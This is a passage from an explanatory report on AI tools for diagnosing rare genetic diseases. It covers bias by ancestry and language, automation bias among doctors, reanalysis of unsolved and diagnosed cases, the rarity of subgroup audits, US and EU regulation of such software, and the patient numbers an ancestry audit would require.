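|---|---|---|
| Right in the Swedish version | 200 | 30 |
| Wrong in the Swedish version | 12 | 258 |

The model is right for 46.0% of the Swedish versions and 42.4% of the Somali ones. Both versions describe the same 500 cases, so the comparison depends only on the 42 letters whose results differ between languages. The model is right only in Swedish for 30 of these and only in Somali for 12. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the Swedish and Somali letters instead described 1,000 patients with different diseases, the gap could easily be chance, because its 95% confidence interval would run from a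 3-point Somali lead to a 10-point Swedish lead.

A model can be right to change its answer when the patient's stated ancestry is changed, because some recessive disorders are much more common in certain populations. A good doctor would also take ancestry into account. Sex matters in the same way for disorders linked to the X chromosome. Disorders caused by de novo variants are better for testing ancestry bias, because these variants arise in every population.

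The largest studies were not designed to test whether models diagnose some groups of patients more accurately than others. Reese and colleagues' prompts gave each patient's sex but not ancestry, and the team compared results by organ system and number of signs. Zhao and colleagues compared results by dataset, medical specialty and disease. Their datasets come from three continents but also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't test fairness. DeepRare was right for 58% of patients in Shanghai and 29% in Boston, but the Shanghai patients came from a centre for genetic diseases, while the Boston records covered general hospital care and took their diagnoses from billing codes. The difference is therefore almost no evidence of whether DeepRare works better for Chinese patients.

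The evidence is better on whether accuracy varies by language. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested models on 4,917 cases covering 360 genetic diseases, each written in ten languages, and found similar accuracy across them. This is encouraging for hospitals outside the English-speaking world, but GPT-4o scored only 19.9% in this study, according to the review by Nguyen and colleagues.

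The researchers also built the cases from HPO terms, so every version contained the same standard list of signs. Real doctors' notes contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and local expressions, which a model may handle less well in a language with little medical text online. The study shows that models can reason from translated terms, but not that they can extract signs equally well from real notes in each language.

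Contamination could also distort a comparison between ancestry groups. If a model could solve 30% of new cases in both groups, but had memorised 25% of the published European cases and 5% of the African ones, it would score 47.5% on the published European cases and 33.5% on the African ones. An evaluator would see a 14-point gap, although the model would be equally accurate for new patients from either group. If the African cases came from a few well-known papers, the model might instead have memorised more of those, and the test would then favour African patients.

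Gaps in the frequency databases can also mislead systems that use variants. DeepRare's Exomiser step filters variants using gnomAD and four other collections, so a harmless variant that is common in Somalia but missing from those databases could reach the language model as a candidate for Hodan. If the variant were in a gene linked to seizures and developmental delay, DeepRare would easily find real papers about that gene and could write a convincing explanation for the wrong diagnosis.

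## Would anyone notice a wrong answer?

A wrong answer would often go unnoticed, especially if it is a diagnosis. Doctors may go back to the DNA of a patient who has no diagnosis, but they rarely recheck a patient who has one. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,045 patients at Boston Children's Hospital. At a doctor's request, the testing laboratory had reanalysed the DNA data of 235 of the 2,677 patients with no reported variant (8.8%), but only 34 of the 1,303 patients with a variant reported as the cause of their disease (2.6%).

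For two of those 34, the laboratory downgraded or removed a variant. Doctors probably asked about diagnoses they already doubted, so the error rate among all 1,303 is likely to be lower. But most of the other diagnoses have had no such check.

### False diagnoses and missed ones

A doctor can notice a wrong diagnosis if the patient's illness doesn't develop as expected. This is difficult if the doctor has never seen another patient with the disease. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosing rare bone diseases* (Javanmardi, Waikel and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 people in that field, most with more than ten years' experience. Of these, 86 found it somewhat or extremely difficult to tell the diseases apart on X-rays. Signs that don't fit the diagnosis are also easy to explain away, because many rare diseases vary from patient to patient.

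The false genetic explanations for heart disease described earlier stayed in patients' records until a laboratory reclassified the variants. These errors could have led relatives to stop heart checks they needed.

*Ending diagnostic odyssey by reanalysis of whole exome sequencing data* describes six patients with suspected but unconfirmed Fanconi anaemia, an inherited failure of the bone marrow. In that disease, certain chemicals make the chromosomes break unusually often, but these patients' breakage tests were negative and their first genetic analyses were inconclusive. Researchers later reanalysed their exome data, collected between 2005 and 2009. One patient had a variant that causes Diamond-Blackfan anaemia, and another had two variants that pointed to dyskeratosis congenita. The correct diagnosis affects care because corticosteroids are a standard treatment for Diamond-Blackfan anaemia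 but not for Fanconi anaemia, and people with dyskeratosis congenita need monitoring for lung and liver disease.

Kyra, a patient in the study of o3 Deep Research, went without a diagnosis for nearly two decades. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), her muscles began to weaken when she was nine, and by 13 she needed a wheelchair and a ventilator. Shortly before her 28th birthday, a genetic counsellor told her that the cause was a variant in the gene *HSPB8* and that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal protein builds up in muscle fibres. The diagnosis brought some closure, but so few people have the disease that doctors know little about its long-term course.

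Until then, Kyra's record looked the same as that of a patient whose disease science can't yet explain. A case can remain "unsolved" in one database after doctors elsewhere have solved it. Seven of the study's 18 diagnoses already existed outside the records the team reviewed, so only 11 of the 376 patients (3%) received a diagnosis that nobody had made before.

### A randomised trial of doctors using a language model

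*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of whether a language model helps doctors diagnose rare diseases, both genetic and non-genetic. The team's model, RaDaR, is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The team recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals through social media and randomly assigned them to use either the internet and RaDaR or the internet without any language model. The physicians worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology, and had a median of four years' experience.

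The 50 cases came from patients with confirmed diagnoses at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. The team cut off each record before the diagnosis or a definitive test appeared. Each physician diagnosed five cases unaided, then reconsidered them with the assigned help. Two reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group had given them, and accepted a closely related disease as correct.

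Without help, the physicians were right about equally often in both groups, 11.5% of the time in the internet-only group and 13.3% in the RaDaR group. With help, the figures rose to 28.0% and 49.4%, a difference of 21 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

The analysis excluded eight physicians who didn't finish. If each group began with 42 people, as planned, six of the eight were in the RaDaR group. Even if those six had got every case wrong and the other two had got every case right, the RaDaR group would still have scored higher, 42% to 31%. The trial is therefore good evidence that RaDaR helps non-specialists with written cases, though it doesn't show what would happen to patients in a clinic.

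The physicians also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Among wrong answers, 65.9% in the RaDaR group had a confidence of 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the internet-only group. These percentages imply the following counts:

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 200 | 180 |
| Right | 56 (28.0%) | 89 (49.4%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (19.5%) | 60 (33.3%) |
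| Wrong, with lower confidence | 105 (52.5%) | 31 (17.2%) |

RaDaR reduced the number of wrong answers, but confident wrong answers rose from about a fifth of all answers to a third. A doctor who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague. The confidence analysis was exploratory, and each physician contributed five answers, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

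Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for cases where RaDaR was wrong. Physicians who made confident errors may have accepted a wrong suggestion or picked the wrong disease from a list that included the right one. Both probably happened, because on records from the same hospital, RaDaR's first five suggestions included the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time, more often than the physicians using it were right.

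### Do doctors trust a machine over their own judgement?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own better judgement. To measure it, researchers need to record a doctor's own answer, show a wrong suggestion and see whether the doctor switches. The RaDaR trial could provide little evidence about this bias because physicians in the RaDaR group rarely had a correct answer to give up. They were right unaided in only 24 of 180 cases.

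The closest study in genetics is *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. Thirty-one medical geneticists looked at 18 photographs, each of a person who had one of five syndromes or was unaffected. They classified each face and rated their confidence, then saw an AI prediction and could change their answer. One group, chosen at random, also saw explanations, including a map of the areas of the face that had influenced the prediction. Accuracy and confidence rose in both groups.

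Average accuracy can rise even when automation bias causes some errors. If AI predictions led geneticists to correct 30 wrong diagnoses and abandon 10 right ones, accuracy would rise, but 10 people would have a worse diagnosis than before.

Studies in other medical fields show more clearly what happens when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

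Those gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of each gap is the benefit of right ones. The researchers also built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then gave 12 wrong ones among the next 40. A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, instead compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's output. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

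Automation bias can also lead to the wrong treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

These rates may not apply to genetics. A laboratory has more time than a radiologist reading a single image, and it has to justify a variant's classification under formal criteria. But experience gave the mammogram readers some protection, and hardly any doctors have experience with a disease that affects one person in a million. A model's confidence scores may also influence reviewers. In the o3 study, reviewers could see these scores, and OpenAI says the scores helped them focus on the most promising candidates.

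### Ways to confirm or overturn a diagnosis

Testing relatives shows whether a variant follows the disease through the family, a pattern called segregation. Suppose a patient with a dominant disease inherited a variant from one parent. If the variant is harmless, each affected sibling has a 50% chance of carrying it, so the chance that three affected siblings all carry it is (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. If the variant causes the disease, all three should carry it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, enough for moderate evidence by the cut-offs given earlier. With only one affected sibling, the ratio is 2, too low even for supporting evidence.

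Segregation can still mislead, because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so a harmless variant close to the real cause would follow the disease too. But a family can also show that a negative test is wrong. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025) describes a family with suspected familial adenomatous polyposis, which causes many bowel polyps and a high risk of cancer. All the affected relatives had inherited the same copy of the *APC* gene, yet routine tests found no fault in it. The cause was a deletion of about 200 DNA letters in a region that the test's probes didn't cover.

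For a recessive disease, parents' DNA shows whether the patient's two variants are on different copies of the gene. If both are on the same copy, the other copy still works, and the variants probably don't explain the disease.

A functional or biochemical test checks for the damage that the diagnosis predicts. Laurie and colleagues found a deletion and a missense variant in *B4GALNT1* in a 58-year-old man who had developed trouble walking. The gene makes an enzyme that helps build certain fats. The man's blood contained less of these fats than normal, which confirmed that the variants affected him. Many genes have no such test. In *Diagnostic performance of automated, streamlined, daily updated exome analysis*, reanalysis led to diagnoses for 31 patients with neurodevelopmental delay, but another 14 had inconclusive results for lack of laboratory evidence.

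If researchers have not yet linked a gene to a disease, doctors can look for similar patients through GeneMatcher, a website that puts doctors and researchers in touch when they enter the same gene. *Evaluating genome sequencing strategies* reports that sequencing patients along with both parents revealed candidate de novo variants that researchers later confirmed through GeneMatcher or published reports. A match is most convincing when the patients share unusual signs. Hodan's delay and seizures are common in genetic disorders, so finding another child with the same signs and a variant in the same gene could be a coincidence.

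Response to treatment is useful evidence only if the treatment is specific to the disease. In pyridoxine-dependent epilepsy, vitamin B6 controls seizures that ordinary drugs don't. If Hodan's seizures stopped on a common epilepsy drug, that would be almost no evidence for a particular gene, because such drugs work in many kinds of epilepsy. Doctors can't use this check for most rare genetic diseases, because they have no specific treatment.

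### Reanalysing unsolved cases

Reanalysis applies new knowledge and better software to stored DNA data. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which reanalysis gave a diagnosis to about 10% of previously undiagnosed people after roughly two years.

Laurie and colleagues describe one of the largest efforts, Solve-RD, which pooled data from 6,004 undiagnosed families, mostly in Europe. Systematic reanalysis gave 506 families (8.4%) a diagnosis, and experts working separately on individual cases diagnosed another 249. In the systematic reanalysis, experts reviewed about nine variants per patient, which took an average of 42.8 minutes, or about 8.5 hours of expert review per diagnosis (6,004 × 42.8 minutes / 506).

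The team examined why earlier analyses had missed 461 of the variants, all of them small changes to the DNA:

| Why earlier analyses had missed the variant | Variants |
|---|---|
| The gene's link to disease was new | 67 |
| ClinVar had added or changed an entry for the variant | 117 |
| The variant wasn't in ClinVar, and the project's experts classified it | 207 |
| ClinVar already listed it as pathogenic, but it seemed a poor fit for the patient | 70 |

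For the 70 variants in the last row, reviewers had already considered the right answer and decided that it did not fully explain the disease. Doctors can therefore be too sceptical of correct suggestions. A tool that persuades them to accept more suggestions would reduce this error, but could also lead them to accept more wrong ones.

Australian researchers worked with the Broad Institute and Microsoft to develop Talos, an open-source program meant to reduce the review work. It reruns the analysis as databases change and returns only variants with new evidence. In tests described in *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale*, Talos found 90% of known diagnoses in patients sequenced with both parents, while returning an average of 1.3 variants per case.

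The developers then ran Microsoft's Talos on 4,735 undiagnosed people and reported 241 new diagnoses (5.1%). If Talos returned 1.3 variants per person here too, experts would have reviewed about 26 variants for each diagnosis, compared with about 107 in Solve-RD. The true figure for Talos is probably higher, because most of these patients were sequenced without their parents. On later monthly runs, experts had to review only one new variant for every 200 patients. Diagnoses came an average of 32 days after the evidence became public.

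Talos returns so few variants partly because it is conservative. Many of the known diagnoses it missed involved recessive variants that had no support in ClinVar and that human analysts had classified using family data or functional tests.

Boston Children's Hospital trained a neural network on the testing laboratory's past reports, then ran it on 2,144 patients with no reported variants. After two rounds of expert review, the hospital sent variants for 42 patients to their doctors, who considered 33 of the variants likely to be the cause. The network's negative examples in training were variants the laboratory hadn't reported, so if the laboratory had missed a particular kind of cause, the network could have learned to miss it too.

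Some reanalysis is now routine. The Australian laboratory VCGS says in *Automated reanalysis using Talos* that every month it will rerun data from eligible undiagnosed patients, going back to 2019.

All these programmes recheck patients without a diagnosis, so they are poorly suited to finding false diagnoses. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* points out that larger population databases have provided evidence against many supposed disease variants, and that expert reviews of the link between a gene and a disease can refute a diagnosis. A monthly run could use the same databases to flag diagnosed patients as well, if their variant turned out to be too common to cause the disease or their gene was no longer linked to it.

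### Who misses out on these checks?

Checks that rely on relatives are hardest to do for patients whose parents can't give samples. In Solve-RD, only 22% of families had data from both parents, and the team could confirm only 41 of the 461 small variants as de novo. In Boston, 19% of patients tested with both parents had a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), compared with 29% of those tested without both. In the 100,000 Genomes Project, both parents took part less often for patients of East or West African ancestry than for those of European ancestry. Migration or the cost of travel can make relatives hard to reach, but the project did not measure the reasons for this difference.

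Matching patients is also harder if few people from the same population have been sequenced. Suppose a recessive variant occurs mainly in Somali families. Other affected children may exist, but if none has had a genetic test, Hodan's doctors won't find them on GeneMatcher. ClinVar is less likely to list the variant, and Talos could then miss it even if Hodan had two copies.

A false diagnosis is harder to overturn for the same reason. As in the *CHAMP1* case, Hodan's doctors might need an East African panel to find out that the variant thought to cause her disease was harmless.

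Access to reanalysis is also unequal. *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* reports that reanalysis often depends on a patient getting back in touch or a doctor asking the laboratory for it. In Boston, doctors had requested it for 9% of white, non-Hispanic patients, 5% of patients from other groups and 3% of those with no recorded race or ethnicity. These percentages are unadjusted, so differences in when patients were tested, their insurance or their first results may explain part of the gap. Even planned reanalysis often did not happen. Of 4,975 patients whose notes mentioned reanalysis, only 15% had received it.

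Automatic reanalysis should narrow this gap, because nobody has to ask for it. But someone still has to contact the family, and the Boston pilot ran into problems when doctors had left the hospital or patients were hard to reach. Families who move often or have no regular doctor could miss a new result.

Biochemical tests and specific treatments depend much less on relatives or on who is in a database. If Hodan's father couldn't give a sample, her best check might be a blood test for the missing product of the suspected gene, provided such a test exists and her hospital can order it.

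## How often are these tools audited, and who requires it?

Audits of these tools are rare, and no law in the United States or the European Union requires one for most of them. An audit here means a test of a finished tool, with results reported separately for each ancestry group or for another subgroup, such as girls or babies.

Internal validation tests a tool on data from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. A tool can pass both without anyone learning how well it works for a particular ethnic group. Suppose a German team tests its software at a London hospital where 5% of the patients have Somali parents, and the software identifies the right disorder for 60% of all patients. It could be right for only 30% of the patients with Somali parents and 61.6% of everyone else. If it worked as well for the first group as for the second,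 the overall figure would be less than two percentage points higher.

### What a review of 81 studies counted

In *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children. They searched seven databases and found 81 studies published between 2016 and June 2026. Of these, 76 (93.8%) reported internal validation. Far fewer reported external validation or had a prospective component, in which researchers collect data after the study begins.

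| Main type of tool | Studies | With external validation | With a prospective component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical machine learning | 38 | 7 | 2 |
| Facial analysis | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Other deep learning | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Language models | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Tools that combine several kinds of data | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 81 | 21 (25.9%) | 12 (14.8%) |

Only ten of the studies in the review compared the tool with clinicians or other experts. The review covers more than genetic diagnosis. The condition studied most often was biliary atresia, a disease of the bile ducts, and only 11 studies involved interpreting variants or genes.

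The review reports how many studies gave accuracy (34) and how many gave sensitivity or specificity (26), but not how many gave ancestry, subgroup results or calibration. It describes the reporting of population diversity only as inconsistent. Even an audit by age would be difficult, because 34 studies gave no numerical information about the children's ages. China and the United States contributed 23 studies each, but the reviewers caution against treating a study's country as the ancestry of its patients. For some studies, they had to infer the country from an author's employer.

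The reviewers put facial analysis in its own category partly because ancestry can affect it, but they did not count how many of the 18 facial studies compared ancestry groups. Few such comparisons are known, and they are small.

### Sixteen calibrated predictors, or seven?

Variant effect predictors are much easier to test than facial software because anyone can run many of them on public lists of variants. Even so, few studies bear on how they perform by ancestry. Bulloni and colleagues catalogued 174 predictors, but Hoffing and colleagues could name only three earlier studies of this kind. The Hoffing study itself and one by Zhou and colleagues on South African and European men bring the total to at least five.

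Zhou and colleagues tested 54 predictors, Hoffing and colleagues compared the accuracy of three, and De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues examined one. Their findings differ on whether predictors work equally well in every group.

More predictors have calibrated cut-offs, which tell a laboratory how much evidence a score provides. Bulloni and colleagues count 16, made up of the 13 missense predictors in ClinGen's 2022 calibration and three added in its 2025 calibration. Hoffing and colleagues refer to seven predictors recommended for clinical use, which is also correct.

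Seven predictors can provide strong evidence that a variant is harmful, as Abderrazzaq, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification*. They are four of the original 13 (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) and all three later ones (AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY_R). Pejaver and colleagues recommended the first four but considered all 13 valid at their calibrated cut-offs, so a laboratory that uses one of the others isn't breaking the rules.

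At most about 9% of the 174 predictors therefore have calibrated cut-offs for missense variants. Bulloni and colleagues report that SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD are still the most widely cited predictors in clinical work, but none of these is among the seven.

Abderrazzaq and colleagues have since calibrated eight tools for in-frame indels, variants that add or remove whole amino acids without disrupting the rest of the protein. None of the eight could provide strong evidence that a variant is harmful. As with the older missense predictors, some developers' own cut-offs were far too lenient. PROVEAN's developers recommended treating any score below −2.5 as harmful, but a deletion needs a score of −9.10 or lower to count as even supporting evidence.

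Calibration is not an audit, because ClinGen's cut-offs are averages over all ancestry groups.

### What US rules require

Many genetic tests in the United States are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long claimed authority over these tests but mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have applied its medical device requirements to most of them over four years.

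A federal court in Texas struck down FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests on 31 March 2025. The court held that these tests are not "devices" under the law, and FDA did not appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*. The ruling leaves most if not all of these tests outside FDA's control. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) restored the regulation's earlier wording that September. FDA's main estimate is that, without the rule, the country would lose about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save about $1.4 billion in costs, although the ranges around the two figures overlap.

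Laboratories must still follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces. CLIA mainly covers the accuracy of a laboratory's measurements. A laboratory could read Hodan's DNA perfectly and meet that standard even if its software then ranked the wrong variant first.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2026, the Enhancing CLIA Act, would confirm that CMS, not FDA, oversees these tests. ASCP, a professional society for pathologists and laboratory staff, reports in *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026) that CMS would have to publish a database of each test's performance and validation. Stricter requirements for laboratories would start two years after the bill became law, according to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of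 2026* (2026). The database could show which laboratories have compared ancestry groups, but only if CMS asked them for those results.

Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) points out that, despite the court ruling, FDA may still regulate software as a device in its own right if its developer intends it to analyse or interpret medical information for clinical use. FDA could then have authority over a program that a laboratory bought to analyse its test results, but not over the test itself.

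Some decision-support software for doctors is also exempt from these rules, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes it from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exclusion does not cover software that analyses a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. Software that analyses a patient's face or processes raw output from a DNA sequencer therefore probably counts as a device.

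A language model that reads Hodan's letters might not count as a medical device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that software offering a differential diagnosis, a list of disorders that could explain the symptoms, can qualify for an exclusion. One condition, in the legal text quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the doctor can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations and doesn't rely primarily on them. DeepRare's links to sources might help it meet this condition.

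FDA loosened its policy in January 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation can now avoid device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the next day FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The conditions for avoiding device requirements concern what the software analyses and how doctors use it, so a developer can meet all of them without testing the software on African patients.

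### What EU rules require

In the EU, software counts as a medical device if its developer intends it for diagnosis. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017 covers software that interprets results from blood and other samples. It puts human genetic tests in the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must review the evidence that a test works before the manufacturer can sell it. Many older tests in this class can stay on sale without that review until the end of 2028, if their manufacturers meet certain conditions. Facial analysis software falls under a parallel regulation for medical devices, because a photograph isn't a sample from the body.

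A hospital that builds a test and uses it only for its own patients is exempt from most of the diagnostic regulation. It still has to meet some conditions, such as having a quality management system. (Hodan's hospital is in London and follows separate British rules, which still accept many products approved for the EU.)

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an audit. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs review by a notified body. The developer must then test the system on data that suitably represent its intended patients and check those data for bias. The instructions must also state how well the system performs for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". A developer could argue that reporting results by ancestry isn't appropriate, especially if it has too few patients to calculate them.

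These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the direct requirements for high-risk AI.

### Tools that nobody has to audit

Developers generally don't have to meet device rules for software they offer only for research. Google DeepMind, for example, provides free AlphaMissense scores for about 71 million possible missense variants. Hodan's laboratory could look up her variant in seconds and use the score as evidence. The laboratory would be responsible for the classification, but no rule would require the laboratory or Google DeepMind to check whether the scores are equally accurate for Somali patients.

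General-purpose language models are in a similar position. Arnold & Porter note that FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, including how its developer designs, describes and markets it. A chatbot may avoid device rules if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even though doctors paste patients' symptoms into it every day.

A free tool may go unaudited because its developer can say that it never intended the tool for patients, and a laboratory that uses the tool may have neither the training data nor enough patients to audit it.

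### Voluntary guidelines

In *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor*, Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers publish open-source code, including the scripts that prepared the data, and free scores for every possible amino acid change in as many human proteins as possible. They also recommend listing every variant used in training, including those used to train any other predictor whose scores are built in, because databases change and naming the source database isn't enough.

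The guidelines also advise against labels that sound like a diagnosis. AlphaMissense labels variants "likely pathogenic" or "likely benign", terms that already have a different clinical definition. A parent who looked up a child's variant could therefore mistake a prediction for a laboratory's conclusion. Livesey and colleagues prefer wording such as PolyPhen-2's "probably damaging".

Developers could follow every recommendation in the guidelines without ever having their predictor audited. The guidelines don't ask them to report accuracy by ancestry, although several of the people who wrote the guidelines also worked on popEVE, whose developers did compare scores across populations. The guidelines mention health equity only briefly, as a reason to share code, which would let other researchers calculate scores using a different reference genome or retrain the predictor on variants from other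 populations.

Checklists for research papers go further. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 for studies of prediction models, calls for performance results for key subgroups, with confidence intervals. STARD-AI, published in 2025 for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes items on bias and fairness. Zhao, Luo and colleagues recommend that studies of paediatric tools report subgroup performance, calibration, clinically important errors, and the exact model version and prompts. Journals can require researchers to follow such checklists, but a company that never publishes a study can ignore them.

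### Why audits are hard to do

To avoid circularity, evaluators need to know what a tool was trained on. Abderrazzaq and colleagues therefore chose only tools whose training data they could obtain. For one of them, INDELpred, removing variants that overlapped with the training data reduced the test set from 3,625 to 1,783. Full disclosure makes a fair test possible, but the test set can end up much smaller, which is a particular problem for the smallest ancestry groups because they have the fewest variants to begin with.

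Livesey and colleagues advise developers not to train on private or commercial data if they can't disclose all the variants. They also criticise licences that prevent independent testing. Some developers restrict access to stop others from building the scores into new predictors, which would create more circularity. That is a risk, but a closed predictor is worse for patients because nobody outside the company can find its errors.

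Calibrated cut-offs and audit results apply only to the tested version of a tool. If a developer replaces a language model every few months, a two-year audit will describe a product that doctors no longer use. *AI in Variant Analysis* warns that an updated model may contradict an earlier report, and recommends that developers track each tool's performance for as long as people use it. Some tools also disappear. Livesey and colleagues found many predictors whose only public version was a website that vanished after a few years.

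Ancestry data are often missing. ClinVar and HGMD don't record the ancestry of the people in whom laboratories found each variant, so Hoffing and colleagues had to rely on gnomAD, whose largest ancestry group is more than 100 times the size of its smallest. Many patient photographs also come without a record of the patient's ancestry.

Privacy rules make these gaps harder to fill, for good reason. Removing a child's name doesn't make her face or genome anonymous. Even a table of results can identify someone. If a hospital reported that a tool had missed the diagnosis in the hospital's only Somali patient with a particular syndrome, local families might know who the patient was.

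To avoid sharing photographs or genomes, each hospital could run the same version of the tool on its own patients and send a coordinating team only the number of right and wrong answers for each disorder and ancestry group. The team would then publish the combined totals. This requires a tool that hospitals can run locally, which rules out many commercial products.

### How many patients would an audit need?

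Suppose a tool ranks the right disorder first for 60% of European patients and 50% of East African patients. The number of patients needed in each group to detect that gap is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 patients in each group.

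European patients are usually easier to find, and including more of them helps up to a point. The table shows how many East African patients an audit would need if the tool were correct for 60% of European patients.

| True gap | With equal numbers of Europeans | With ten times as many Europeans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,531 | 853 |
| 10 points | 385 | 216 |
| 20 points | 95 | 52 |

Detecting a 10-point gap would still require about 197 patients from the group being compared with Europeans, even if the number of Europeans were unlimited. An audit that compared five ancestry groups with Europeans, and corrected for the five comparisons, would need about 570 patients in each group if all the groups were the same size.

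Smaller audits can easily give false reassurance. A study with 100 patients in each group would miss a real 10-point gap about 70% of the time. The paper might then report "no significant difference by ancestry", and a hospital could take that to mean the tool is fair.

The patients must also have confirmed diagnoses so that auditors can check whether the tool was right. In the 100,000 Genomes Project, scientists recorded about one diagnostic variant for every five East African patients. At that rate, finding 385 diagnosed patients would require sequencing about 1,900 East African patients, roughly 12 times as many as the project had. Even with ten times as many diagnosed Europeans for comparison, about 1,100 East African patients would still need to be sequenced.

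The same formula applies to a predictor's sensitivity, with pathogenic variants in place of patients. Zhou and colleagues had only 39 pathogenic variants from African participants with ClinVar labels.

Evaluators can test language models on fewer cases, using pairs of letters that differ only in the stated ancestry.

No audit could find 385 patients per ancestry group with a single ultra-rare disorder, so evaluators have to combine many disorders and give each disorder the same weight in every group. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, so 385 is closer to a minimum than a target.
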